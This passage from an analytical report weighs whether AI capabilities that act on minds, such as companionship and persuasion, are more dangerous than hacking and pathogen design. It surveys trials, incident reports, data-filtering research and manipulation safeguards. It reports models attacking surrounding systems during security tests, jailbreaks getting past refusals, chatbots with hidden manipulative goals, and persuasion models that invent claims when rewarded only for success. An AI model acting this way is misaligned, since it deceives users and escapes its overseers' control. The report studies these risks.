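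Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, add that the trial had recruited 2,539 people, so about 61% didn't finish. They also used software to search more than three million conversations from ordinary use for signs such as affection, loneliness or dependence. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most showed any given sign rarely or never. The top tenth of users showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations.

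An average can therefore hide most of the emotional use, and perhaps most of the harm. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time. If one in a thousand became dependent on it, that would be 400,000 people, but a trial with 981 participants would include only about one such person on average.

### Friendly and cold versions of the same model

Kirk and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of companionship by varying how strongly a model's replies encouraged a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Adding it made Llama-3.1-70B joke, show emotion and express interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Its replies were equally coherent at every setting.

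In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The friendly versions had these effects in the main trial, compared with the cold ones:

| Outcome | Difference (points on a 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 |
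| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Relying on the AI | 2.7 |
| Finding the AI helpful | 0.2 (could be chance) |

People became more attached to the friendly models even as they enjoyed them less. Sadness at parting grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The researchers classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the AI more while liking it less. This label describes trends in people's ratings over four weeks and is not a clinical diagnosis. The researchers estimated that friendly models produced one additional case for every 23 people, and one for every 11 when combined with emotional topics, which is closer to real companionship.

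The friendly models made people feel a little better right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the emotional-topics group did no worse than people who had only one conversation, so the emotional conversations may have been a poor use of time rather than harmful.

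Over a month of conversations, people who talked to the warmer models also became about 5 points more inclined to think that AI really is conscious. A single conversation had no such effect. It was apparently enough for the models to act as if they had feelings, without arguing the point, so a test of persuasive arguments would miss this kind of influence.

### Three weeks of agreement

In a 2026 trial on chatbot flattery, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it twelve times over three weeks.

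People who used the agreeable version ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They didn't spend less time with others, but they seem to have judged their friends and family more harshly because the AI made them feel almost as understood. They also became almost as willing to go to the AI for personal advice as to the people close to them.

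The effects are small, and the experiment was designed to bring them out. The topics were questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement is most likely to mislead. The researchers also removed affirming language from the neutral version, so it was probably less agreeable than most commercial chatbots. Like the British trial, this one found no difference in emotional wellbeing between the versions.

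The two trials and the ChatGPT data seem to differ on who is at risk. Phang and colleagues found intense emotional use concentrated in a small group. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects they measured weren't concentrated among people with few friends or agreeable personalities. Both findings could be right if warm chatbots affect many people slightly and a few seriously.

### Evidence that companions help

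The most direct evidence of benefit comes from short experiments on loneliness. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant. It helped about as much as talking to a human stranger, mainly because people felt heard. The review also cites a six-week study in which a wellness companion improved college students' emotional and general wellbeing compared with that of students who didn't get the app.

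Another study in the review found that texting daily with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting daily with an AI. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. Even if an AI helps less, it could still be worth having, because not everyone who feels lonely at midnight has a person to text.

These results conflict less with the longer trials than they seem to. The short studies often compare using a companion with being alone or doing something else, while the trials mainly compare a warm AI with a colder one. Using a companion could be better than being alone but no better than using a colder chatbot.

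Evidence over longer periods is less encouraging but harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing, through less contact with other humans. This doesn't show that the companionship is the cause, since people who are already withdrawing from others may be more likely to keep a companion.

### Do lonely people turn to AI, or does AI make them lonely?

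The same difficulty affects the largest recent survey of young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier. About 93% of the sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI doesn't seem to have replaced friendship for most of them.

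The link with loneliness has at least three possible explanations. Lonely people may seek out AI, AI may make people lonelier, or something else may cause both. As an example of the third, in an imagined group of 1,000 young people, 200 have just moved to a new town. Among them, 60% are lonely and 60% use an AI companion. Among the other 800, 20% are lonely and 25% use one. In this example, moving increases both loneliness and AI use, and the AI has no effect on anybody's loneliness.

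A survey of all 1,000 would still find that 35% of the AI users were lonely, compared with about 25% of everyone else. The companions would look harmful only because the newcomers were both lonelier and more likely to use them. Researchers can adjust for a move if they asked about it, but not for every such difference. Gallup's researchers say their findings can't show which explanation is right.

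### Deaths of young users

The most serious accusations against companion products come from lawsuits. NBC News reported in 2024 on one that blamed Character.AI for a Florida teenager's suicide, and other cases have followed the deaths of young users. A complaint doesn't prove that a product caused a death, and many things can contribute to a suicide. But the trials provide almost no evidence against these claims, because they studied adults under supervision and were far too small to detect rare, severe harms. If a product led to one death for every 100,000 users, we would expect 0.02 deaths in a trial of 2,000 people and 200 among 20 million users.

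Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, Futurism reported. The bankruptcy reveals two further risks to users, though it doesn't settle whether the product caused any deaths. The first is to privacy, because people tell companions a great deal about themselves. TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. The second is the sudden loss of a companion. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, some users reacted with something like grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. A company can therefore hurt attached users by changing or closing a product, even if the change is meant to make it safer.

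### Rules for companion products

Legislators have mostly responded by regulating companion products and who may use them. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also take steps against sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

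New York's companion law, which took effect in November 2025, requires a similar procedure for users at risk of suicide, and reminders at least every three hours that the companion isn't human. It applies to adults as well as minors. China's draft rules on human-like AI, published in December 2025, went further. The draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before minors used AI for emotional companionship. It also barred companies from making dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal.

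These rules apply regardless of how capable the underlying model is, so they cover a small, old model in a companion app but not a far more powerful one that only writes code. This fits the evidence reasonably well, but some of the safeguards look weak. The heaviest user in the OpenAI–MIT trial averaged 28 minutes a day, so a reminder after two or three hours would rarely, if ever, have appeared. Participants in the British trial became attached even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

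China's rule on design goals is closer to the cause of the problem, but training an AI on users' approval can make people dependent on it even if no one intended that. A rule based on measured effects, such as how many users try to cut down and fail, would cover both intended and unintended dependence. It would be harder to enforce because companies would have to collect sensitive information about their users.

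### Design, exposure and capability

Companionship acts directly on human minds, but its harms seem to depend more on how companies design a product and how long people use it than on what the model can do. Kirk and colleagues changed people's attachment by making a single model warmer or colder, and moderate warmth had a stronger effect than the most extreme warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues got different results from one version of GPT-4o by changing its instructions. The sentences that kept people talking to Jessie took no skill to produce, although GPT-4 had generated the conversation before them.

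Even a crude chatbot can get a social response. De Freitas and colleagues found that 23% of a sample of conversations with Cleverbot, which has been online since 2008, included a goodbye. People don't usually say goodbye to a search engine, though the goodbyes to Cleverbot may be only politeness.

None of these trials compared a weak model with a strong one, so they don't rule out that capability matters. The model in the British trial was also far smaller than the leading systems. A more capable companion might hold people's interest after the novelty wears off, or use their trust to change their politics, as Barnes feared. None of the trials tested whether attached users are easier to persuade.

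For now, a capability threshold would be a poor way to control companions, because a model far below any plausible threshold for persuasion can still encourage dependence. A developer who put companionship in a mind-directed tier would have to test finished products with real users for weeks. Some checks could be much quicker. The audit of goodbyes needed only 200 short conversations per app, and two people classifying the replies almost always agreed. A regulator could repeat the audit after every major update, and Flourish's result suggests that a companion app can pass it.

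## Are capabilities that act through the environment less dangerous?

A stricter tier for mind-directed capabilities makes sense only if they tend to do more harm than those in the lower tier. The trials of AI companions found mostly small average effects, with serious harm possible in rare cases. In the second half of 2026, developers and governments had more urgent reasons to worry about hacking and biology, though the catastrophes they fear haven't happened there either.

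### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits (programs that take advantage of those flaws), all without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

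Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that weren't publicly known. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

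These results measure ability rather than harm. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, then judged them sufficient and limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals, OpenAI adds separate systems that watch for misuse.

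A model can also do damage when nobody has asked it to. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in a test of this kind. OpenAI later simulated the situation by giving models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but another round of training could change a model's propensity to attack and leave its skill intact.

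### Attacks by people using AI

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing what they want. In late September 2026, Martin reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reported that the NCSC had observed such a rise since September.

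Many of the attacks used ARTEX, a free program that directs a language model through the stages of a break-in. In an alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI said some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In another case, attackers compromised a backup service and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. ARTEX's developer withdrew the original code in October, but others had already copied and modified it.

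On 5 December the FBI warned that largely automated attacks had targeted several kinds of critical infrastructure since at least October. Its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as an executive order requires. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI didn't name the agencies attacked or the people responsible. She also reports that the American cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

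The NCSC said, however, that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, that the attacks were easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Attackers were mostly combining these programs with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. So abilities like Astra's seem to have contributed little to the rise. The rise shows that a fairly modest capability can cause a lot of trouble once many people have it, but not what they would do with a much stronger one.

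That question may soon matter more. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, which contained no planted flaw. On 1 December the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose less of their technology to the internet.

### Can AI help a novice make a virus?

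Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its Mythos 5.1 model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

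MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examined the public evidence for the decision about Mythos 5.1. It found that most of the case depended on people trying out the model and concluding that it lacked good strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. Testing for these is sensible but takes a lot of skilled labour, and the newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

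The best direct evidence about novices is more reassuring. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the experiments, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

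Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But nine successes were too few to tell whether AI gave no help or moderate help. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

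*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often been wrong, for instance about which pieces of DNA to use. These errors may help explain the poor results, which had also been attributed to laboratory work requiring practical skill that nobody can learn from text. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice on the same questions, so the trial is weak evidence about current systems. But a correct answer is still some way from a successful experiment, and only another trial in a real laboratory would show how much the better advice helps.

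### Eight capabilities compared

The table below rates four mind-directed capabilities and four environment-directed ones. Severity is for one bad but plausible incident:

- 1: a small setback.
- 2: serious harm to an individual, such as death or the loss of their savings.
- 3: serious harm to thousands of people or to a public institution.
- 4: thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
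- 5: millions of deaths or something comparable.

"Evidence" means how well anyone has documented this kind of harm from AI, even on a smaller scale. The ratings are rough judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see what follows.

| Capability | Severity | Speed | Reversibility | People reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion | 3 | Days to weeks | Medium | Millions | Moderate |
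| Scams | 2 | Hours to weeks | Medium | Millions | Moderate |
| Companionship | 2 | Months | Medium | Millions | Moderate |
| Tutoring | 1 | Months to years | High | Millions | Weak |
| Vulnerability discovery | 4 | Hours | Medium | Millions | Strong |
| Pathogen design | 5 | Weeks to months | Low | Potentially everyone | Weak |
| Industrial robotics | 2 | Seconds | Low | Dozens | Weak |
| Automated AI research | 5 | Months to years | Low | Potentially everyone | Weak |

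Political persuasion gets a 3 because a campaign could tip a close election. A campaign can message millions of people, and it needs days or weeks to reach enough of them. Voters can later remove a government but can't undo everything it did. The evidence is moderate because it comes mainly from experiments.

A scam can take someone's savings in an afternoon or after weeks of building trust. Banks sometimes recover the money. Automated messages could reach millions of people. It is hard to tell how much of a fraudster's success is due to AI.

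The worst outcomes alleged so far from AI companionship are the deaths of individual users. Attachment builds over weeks or months. Most users can stop and recover, but some harm is permanent. Millions of people use AI companions. The evidence of harm is moderate because the trials documented only mild harms.

A bad AI tutor usually wastes some of a pupil's time or lowers their marks, and a better lesson can repair the damage. Its errors build up slowly over a school year, and one product could serve millions of pupils, but there is little evidence of serious harm. A tutor that taught a country's children a false history would deserve a much higher rating, but that would be propaganda, which belongs in the first row.

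Vulnerability discovery gets a 4 because an attack could shut down hospitals or a power grid. The attacks with ARTEX show that attackers can break in within hours, and millions of people may depend on the same flawed program. Staff can restore computers from backups but can't make stolen records secret again. The evidence is the strongest in the table because criminals are already doing this, though nobody has yet caused harm on the scale of a 4.

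A new disease could kill millions as it spread over weeks or months, and nobody could take it back. The evidence that AI could design one is weak. Researchers have used a model trained on genetic sequences to generate working bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026) doubts that these were new and compares the work to training a model on many copies of a famous poem and then prompting it with the opening line.

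An industrial robot can kill a worker in seconds, and nothing can reverse that. But it endangers only the people near it, and factories already use barriers and emergency stops. Decades of injuries from conventional robots provide little evidence about robots that AI systems control.

Automated AI research gets a 5 because it could produce dangerous systems faster than people learn to control them. This might take months or years and affect everyone, and developers couldn't easily undo a discovery. The evidence concerns speed more than harm, and the link from faster research to catastrophe has been argued but not observed. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and asked them to make a training program run faster. People using the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6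 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold gain on one task.

### Three ways to rank them

A developer who used the mind/environment axis would rank the first four capabilities above the other four. Ranking by severity, with reversibility to break ties, gives a different order. Developers already pay attention to reversibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, assesses reversible and irreversible threats from a misaligned model separately.

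The third ordering comes from Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, a database of 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Its causal scheme classifies each risk by three things:

- Entity: whether a human or an AI system causes the harm.
- Intent: whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal.
- Timing: whether it happens before or after the system's deployment.

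Each has an "other" option, which covers cases such as harm that arises from people and AI interacting. Slattery and colleagues describe risks this way without ranking them, so any ranking needs an extra assumption. One reasonable assumption is that deliberate harm by humans should come first, ahead of accidents, because attackers look for ways around safeguards.

| Capability | Mind/environment axis | Severity, then reversibility | Causal scheme, deliberate human harm first |
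|---|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion | Joint 1st | 4th | Joint 1st: human, intentional, after deployment |
| Scams | Joint 1st | Joint 6th | Joint 1st: human, intentional, after deployment |
| Companionship | Joint 1st | Joint 6th | Joint 5th: interaction, unintentional, after deployment |
| Tutoring | Joint 1st | 8th | Joint 5th: AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| Vulnerability discovery | Joint 5th | 3rd | Joint 1st: human, intentional, after deployment |
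| Pathogen design | Joint 5th | Joint 1st | Joint 1st: human, intentional, after deployment |
| Industrial robotics | Joint 5th | 5th | Joint 5th: AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| Automated AI research | Joint 5th | Joint 1st | Joint 5th: AI, unintentional, before deployment |

Pairing each mind-directed capability with each environment-directed one gives 16 pairs. The axis ranks the mind-directed capability higher in all 16, but the severity ordering does so in only one, political persuasion over industrial robotics. The causal ordering matches the severity ordering more closely. Its upper and lower groups also form 16 pairs, and the severity ordering has 10 of these in the same order, 4 in the reverse order and 2 tied.

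The axis does badly even if some of the ratings are wrong. If persuasion could lead to mass killing and deserves a 5 with low reversibility, the axis would be correct for 2 pairs, with 2 ties. If instead all four mind-directed capabilities deserve one more point, perhaps because each reaches so many people, it would be correct for 3 pairs, with 1 tie.

These examples don't justify simply reversing the axis, because three of the four environment-directed capabilities were listed because people already consider them extremely dangerous. Replacing those three with capabilities like weather forecasting and spreadsheet design would make the group look much less dangerous. The selection matters less when asking whether the strictest tier contains the worst capabilities. A developer who relied on the axis would put Astra's hacking skills and any help with pathogens in the lower tier, and would need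 so many exceptions that the axis would hardly affect the classification.

The causal scheme also gets severity wrong, putting scams level with pathogens and automated AI research level with tutoring. And one capability can fall into several categories. When a criminal uses a model to break into a bank, a human causes the harm deliberately after deployment, whereas the model that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing. But these differences help in choosing safeguards. OpenAI similarly divides its protections for Astra into those that stop malicious users and those that contain a model acting without permission. The second group must also work during development.

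### Harm that deaths and dollars may miss

The best defence of the axis is that the severity scale gives more weight to harms that are easy to count. Attackers steal records on a particular day, and a hospital can count its patients. Damage to people's judgement has no obvious date, and if nearly everyone uses the same assistants, there is nobody left to compare the users with.

Suppose an assistant with 100 million users gives slightly slanted advice, and each user consults it on ten important decisions a year. If the slant spoils one decision in a thousand, it causes a million bad decisions a year. At an average cost of $5,000 each, the damage is $5 billion a year. That is well short of OpenAI's bar for severe harm, which is hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would add up to $200 billion in 40 years. An investigator who looked at any single decision would probably blame the user. Some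 losses, such as a friendship ended on bad advice, wouldn't appear in the total.

Researchers do recognise harms like these. Slattery and colleagues' second classification, by type of harm, includes overreliance on AI, loss of human agency and the loss of a shared sense of reality. They describe people becoming "cognitively enfeebled" by handing over too many decisions. If, as Linch argues, such damage also makes other mistakes harder to correct, the ratings for persuasion and companionship could be far too low.

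That would be a good reason to move those two capabilities up, but a weak one for moving up scams or tutoring, and a good tutor should improve people's judgement. Systems that aren't designed to change minds can also cause this kind of harm. A programmer who lets an agent write all the code may gradually lose the ability to review it, and an engineer who accepts every design an agent proposes may stop noticing the bad ones. Both agents are environment-directed, yet both could weaken human judgement as much as a companion does. A trial could test for this by having people work with an assistant for a year and then measuring how many of its errors they still catch.

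## Can one kind of capability be limited without the other?

The mind/environment axis could be useful even if it ranks dangers badly, as long as developers could limit one kind of capability and leave the other intact. A company might want to sell a tutor that can't help anyone grow a virus, or a drug-design model that can't manipulate its users. Developers already have a fairly good idea of how to make the tutor. The drug-design model is much harder to make, because a model can learn to influence people from almost any text that people have written.

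### An AI that knows only science and engineering

The most complete separation anyone has proposed is probably "STEM AI", a design discussed in the safety researcher Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal workings with transparency tools to check that its reasoning always stays within those subjects. The design resembles Garrabrant's boundary around subjects without people.

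A model with no detailed picture of human behaviour should be much worse at tricking people. Hubinger thought it could still be enormously valuable, since problems like protein folding are purely scientific and solving them could help cure major diseases. But he wasn't sure it would be safe. A very capable STEM AI might still develop aims that conflict with people's, and even if it kept to its permitted subjects, it might build a second model that went beyond them.

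His more serious objection is that such a system couldn't help researchers make other AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people and what they want. A STEM AI might therefore speed up the development of advanced AI without making it any safer.

STEM AI also does little to prevent misuse. The system could be excellent at finding software flaws, and its knowledge of virology would make it far more helpful to someone trying to start an epidemic than a socially skilled chatbot that knew no biology. The approach mainly protects against a system that deceives its own overseers.

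Kumar and Garrabrant had already described two practical difficulties in *Thoughts on Human Models*. First, somebody has to turn a human goal into a precise task that doesn't mention people. Second, the task will reveal something about people anyway. Even an abstract puzzle contains information about whoever designed it. If engineers ask for a vaccine that works in a single dose and doesn't make the arm sore, a capable system could infer that its users miss appointments and dislike pain.

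Current training goes in the opposite direction. Developers start with large amounts of text that people wrote for one another, then adjust the model according to human approval. Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models. So a developer who wanted a STEM AI would have to start again with different data. Scientific papers alone wouldn't be safe, since scientists also use them to defend methods, answer critics and promote their results. Narrow systems that predict protein shapes already come close to a STEM AI, but they can't plan a research programme.

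### Keeping research on human weaknesses out of training

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (2025), the law professor Martin Skladany made the less drastic proposal that lawmakers ban the use of behavioural economics and neuroscience research as training data. The ban would cover findings such as loss aversion (people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain), anchoring (the first number people hear pulls their later judgements towards it), and how rewards and time pressure affect the brain.

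Skladany calls such exclusions "datarails", by analogy with the guardrails that companies put on a model's outputs. He argues that guardrails lead to an endless contest with people who find ways around them, whereas a company can review its data before training. Inspectors could check random samples of the data, and governments could pay hackers who got a model to reveal banned knowledge. He would allow exceptions for medical research and for educational tools that developers kept separate from other systems.

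He concedes that an AI system might work out the same weaknesses from the way people communicate. That seems likely, since hagglers used anchoring long before anyone studied it, and a model could learn it from novels or online arguments. Also, in the persuasion experiments, supplying facts changed opinions more than psychological technique did. A model that had never seen a paper on behavioural economics might therefore argue almost as well, though it would be worse at explaining to a user why a "last chance" offer is so tempting.

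Kumar and Garrabrant advised modeling people very well or not at all. Skladany's ban would produce a model between those extremes, which has a great deal of information about people but lacks some of the research that could help them protect themselves.

### Does removing a subject remove an ability?

Filtering training data works well when the target is knowledge of a particular subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models after removing text on weapons-relevant biology. A keyword search cleared about 92% of the documents for training, and in one version a second program judged some of the rest. The models had little knowledge of the missing subject but did as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered data. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, over ten times as much as models given safeguards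 only after training.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little knowledge of biology. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by suppressing medical knowledge during training. Restoring that knowledge took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

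Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, is easier to reverse than filtering the training data. In Rathi and Radford's tests, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore medical knowledge after their best filter as after unlearning.

All of these results concern biology or medicine, and none of the experiments tried to remove the ability to persuade. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. Persuasion seems more like a tendency, because examples of it appear wherever someone argues, apologises or advertises. Even biology is hard to separate from related subjects. The stricter of two filters in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

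Filtering also does less to limit a model when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer questions about the missing biology when the researchers gave them a summary of the relevant paper. This matters for persuasion because the other person in a conversation supplies much of what a persuader needs, including what they believe and why.

The closest evidence on mind-directed behaviour concerns deception. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) points out that unlearning targets what a model knows, whereas deception depends on the situation. Training a model to answer as it would in a neutral situation removed almost all the deception, but the model also began to act as though the situation didn't exist. For example, a model negotiating for a seller might stop lying about a car but also forget that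 it represents the seller.

Hacking may be nearly as hard to remove. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built models with removable parts, each of which absorbed one subject during training. Switching off a part removed most of what the model had learned about virology, nuclear physics or cybersecurity. But they warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. A model that understands code well enough to write it can probably find flaws in it too, even if it has never read a paper on security. Removing subjects therefore works better for narrow bodies of knowledge than for general skills, which hacking and persuasion more closely resemble.

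### Which safeguards suit which side?

Developers have other safeguards besides changing the training data. The table compares them, drawing partly on results from the persuasion and companion experiments.

| Safeguard | Environment-directed capabilities | Mind-directed capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Effective for biology, less certain for hacking | Untested for persuasion and probably impractical |
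| Refusal training | Stops most open requests | Stops some open requests, but not unprompted flattery |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Suited to recognisable subjects | Better at false claims than at slanted advice |
| Access for vetted users | Suits virologists and security teams | Could limit mass messaging, but doesn't protect a user who is the target |
| Telling people they are talking to an AI | Little use | Weak protection |
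| Limits on session length or memory | Could interrupt a long project | Aimed at dependence, with little evidence so far |
| Monitoring for influence campaigns | Similar monitoring can find attackers | Finds coordinated accounts, not a slanted assistant |

Refusal training, classifiers and vetted access apply to both kinds of capability, so a developer that put them in separate tiers would still use many of the same safeguards for each. Vetted access works best for specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dual-use information in a separate database that a filtered model could consult only when working for a trusted user.

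The safeguards specific to capabilities that act on minds are mostly weak. According to Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, labelling content as AI-generated hasn't proved effective against manipulation, and people who know a lot about AI are just as likely to be deceived. To affect most users, time limits would have to be much stricter than the current reminders, which appear after two or three hours. Removing a chatbot's memory may not help much either, since Kirk and colleagues found that memory mostly had no effect on how people felt about a model.

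### Why a pathogen is easier to recognise than manipulation

A request for help with a pathogen usually names an organism, a technique or a purpose. Someone can disguise the request, but a useful answer still has to contain technical details that a classifier can look for. Some cases are hard because vaccine researchers need some of the same information, but the subject is still visible in the text. Rathi and Radford's classifier for medical documents scored 0.94 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

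Whether a message is manipulative often depends on facts outside the conversation. Suppose a financial assistant writes, "I'd hate for you to miss this, and the offer ends on Friday." This is considerate if the offer is good and really does end on Friday, but manipulative if the assistant's owner earns a commission and a better fund is available. Because the words are the same in both cases, a classifier would need information about the commission and the other fund to tell them apart.

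People also disagree when judging manipulation in conversations. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained annotators rated how manipulative 17 conversations were on a five-point scale and gave the same score to only six. Their ratings did separate conversations with a manipulative model from ordinary ones almost perfectly, so the difficulty is mainly in judging the degree of manipulation. Annotators for *CLAIM* (2025) agreed only moderately on which manipulative techniques appeared in courtroom dialogues, with a score of 0.41 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

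Classifiers do better when they have a record to check against. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), a classifier that identified false or misleading sales claims matched human judgement in all 30 test cases. Another classifier, which judged the slant of a committee discussion, matched human judgement only 76.9% of the time, and the researchers dropped it because they had required 85%.

Researchers disagree on which techniques to forbid. Skladany wants to keep anchoring out of training data, and under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, anchoring would count as manipulation if it exploited a bias in a way that degraded someone's decision. But Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, list anchoring as an acceptable strategy.

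### Tests of protection against manipulation

The most encouraging test gave people a second AI system as an adviser. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, with a chatbot's help. Some of the chatbots had a hidden goal, and users made the decision that served it 65.4% of the time. When a "warden" model read the conversation and sent the user private warnings, this fell to 30.4%. The warden was a weaker model than the manipulator, which matters because a protective system may not always be the most capable one.

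The warden also made people suspicious of honest chatbots, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. The harm is small per conversation but perhaps large overall. Suppose 40 of 1,000 conversations involve a manipulative chatbot. At the rates in the experiment, the warden would prevent 14 bad decisions and spoil about 83 good ones. If both mistakes were equally harmful, the warden would be worthwhile only if at least about one conversation in five was manipulative. The harms may well differ, since some users who became wary of sharing a folder sent the necessary files instead.

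Wei and colleagues tested ways to make persuasive models more honest. They trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials and rewarded them for convincing a juror, played by another model. With a stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The best remedy combined guidance on acceptable strategies with a few honest examples and penalties for misconduct. Training the models to detect fabrications didn't reliably help. Companies that train agents to sell or negotiate could therefore teach them to lie by rewarding success alone.

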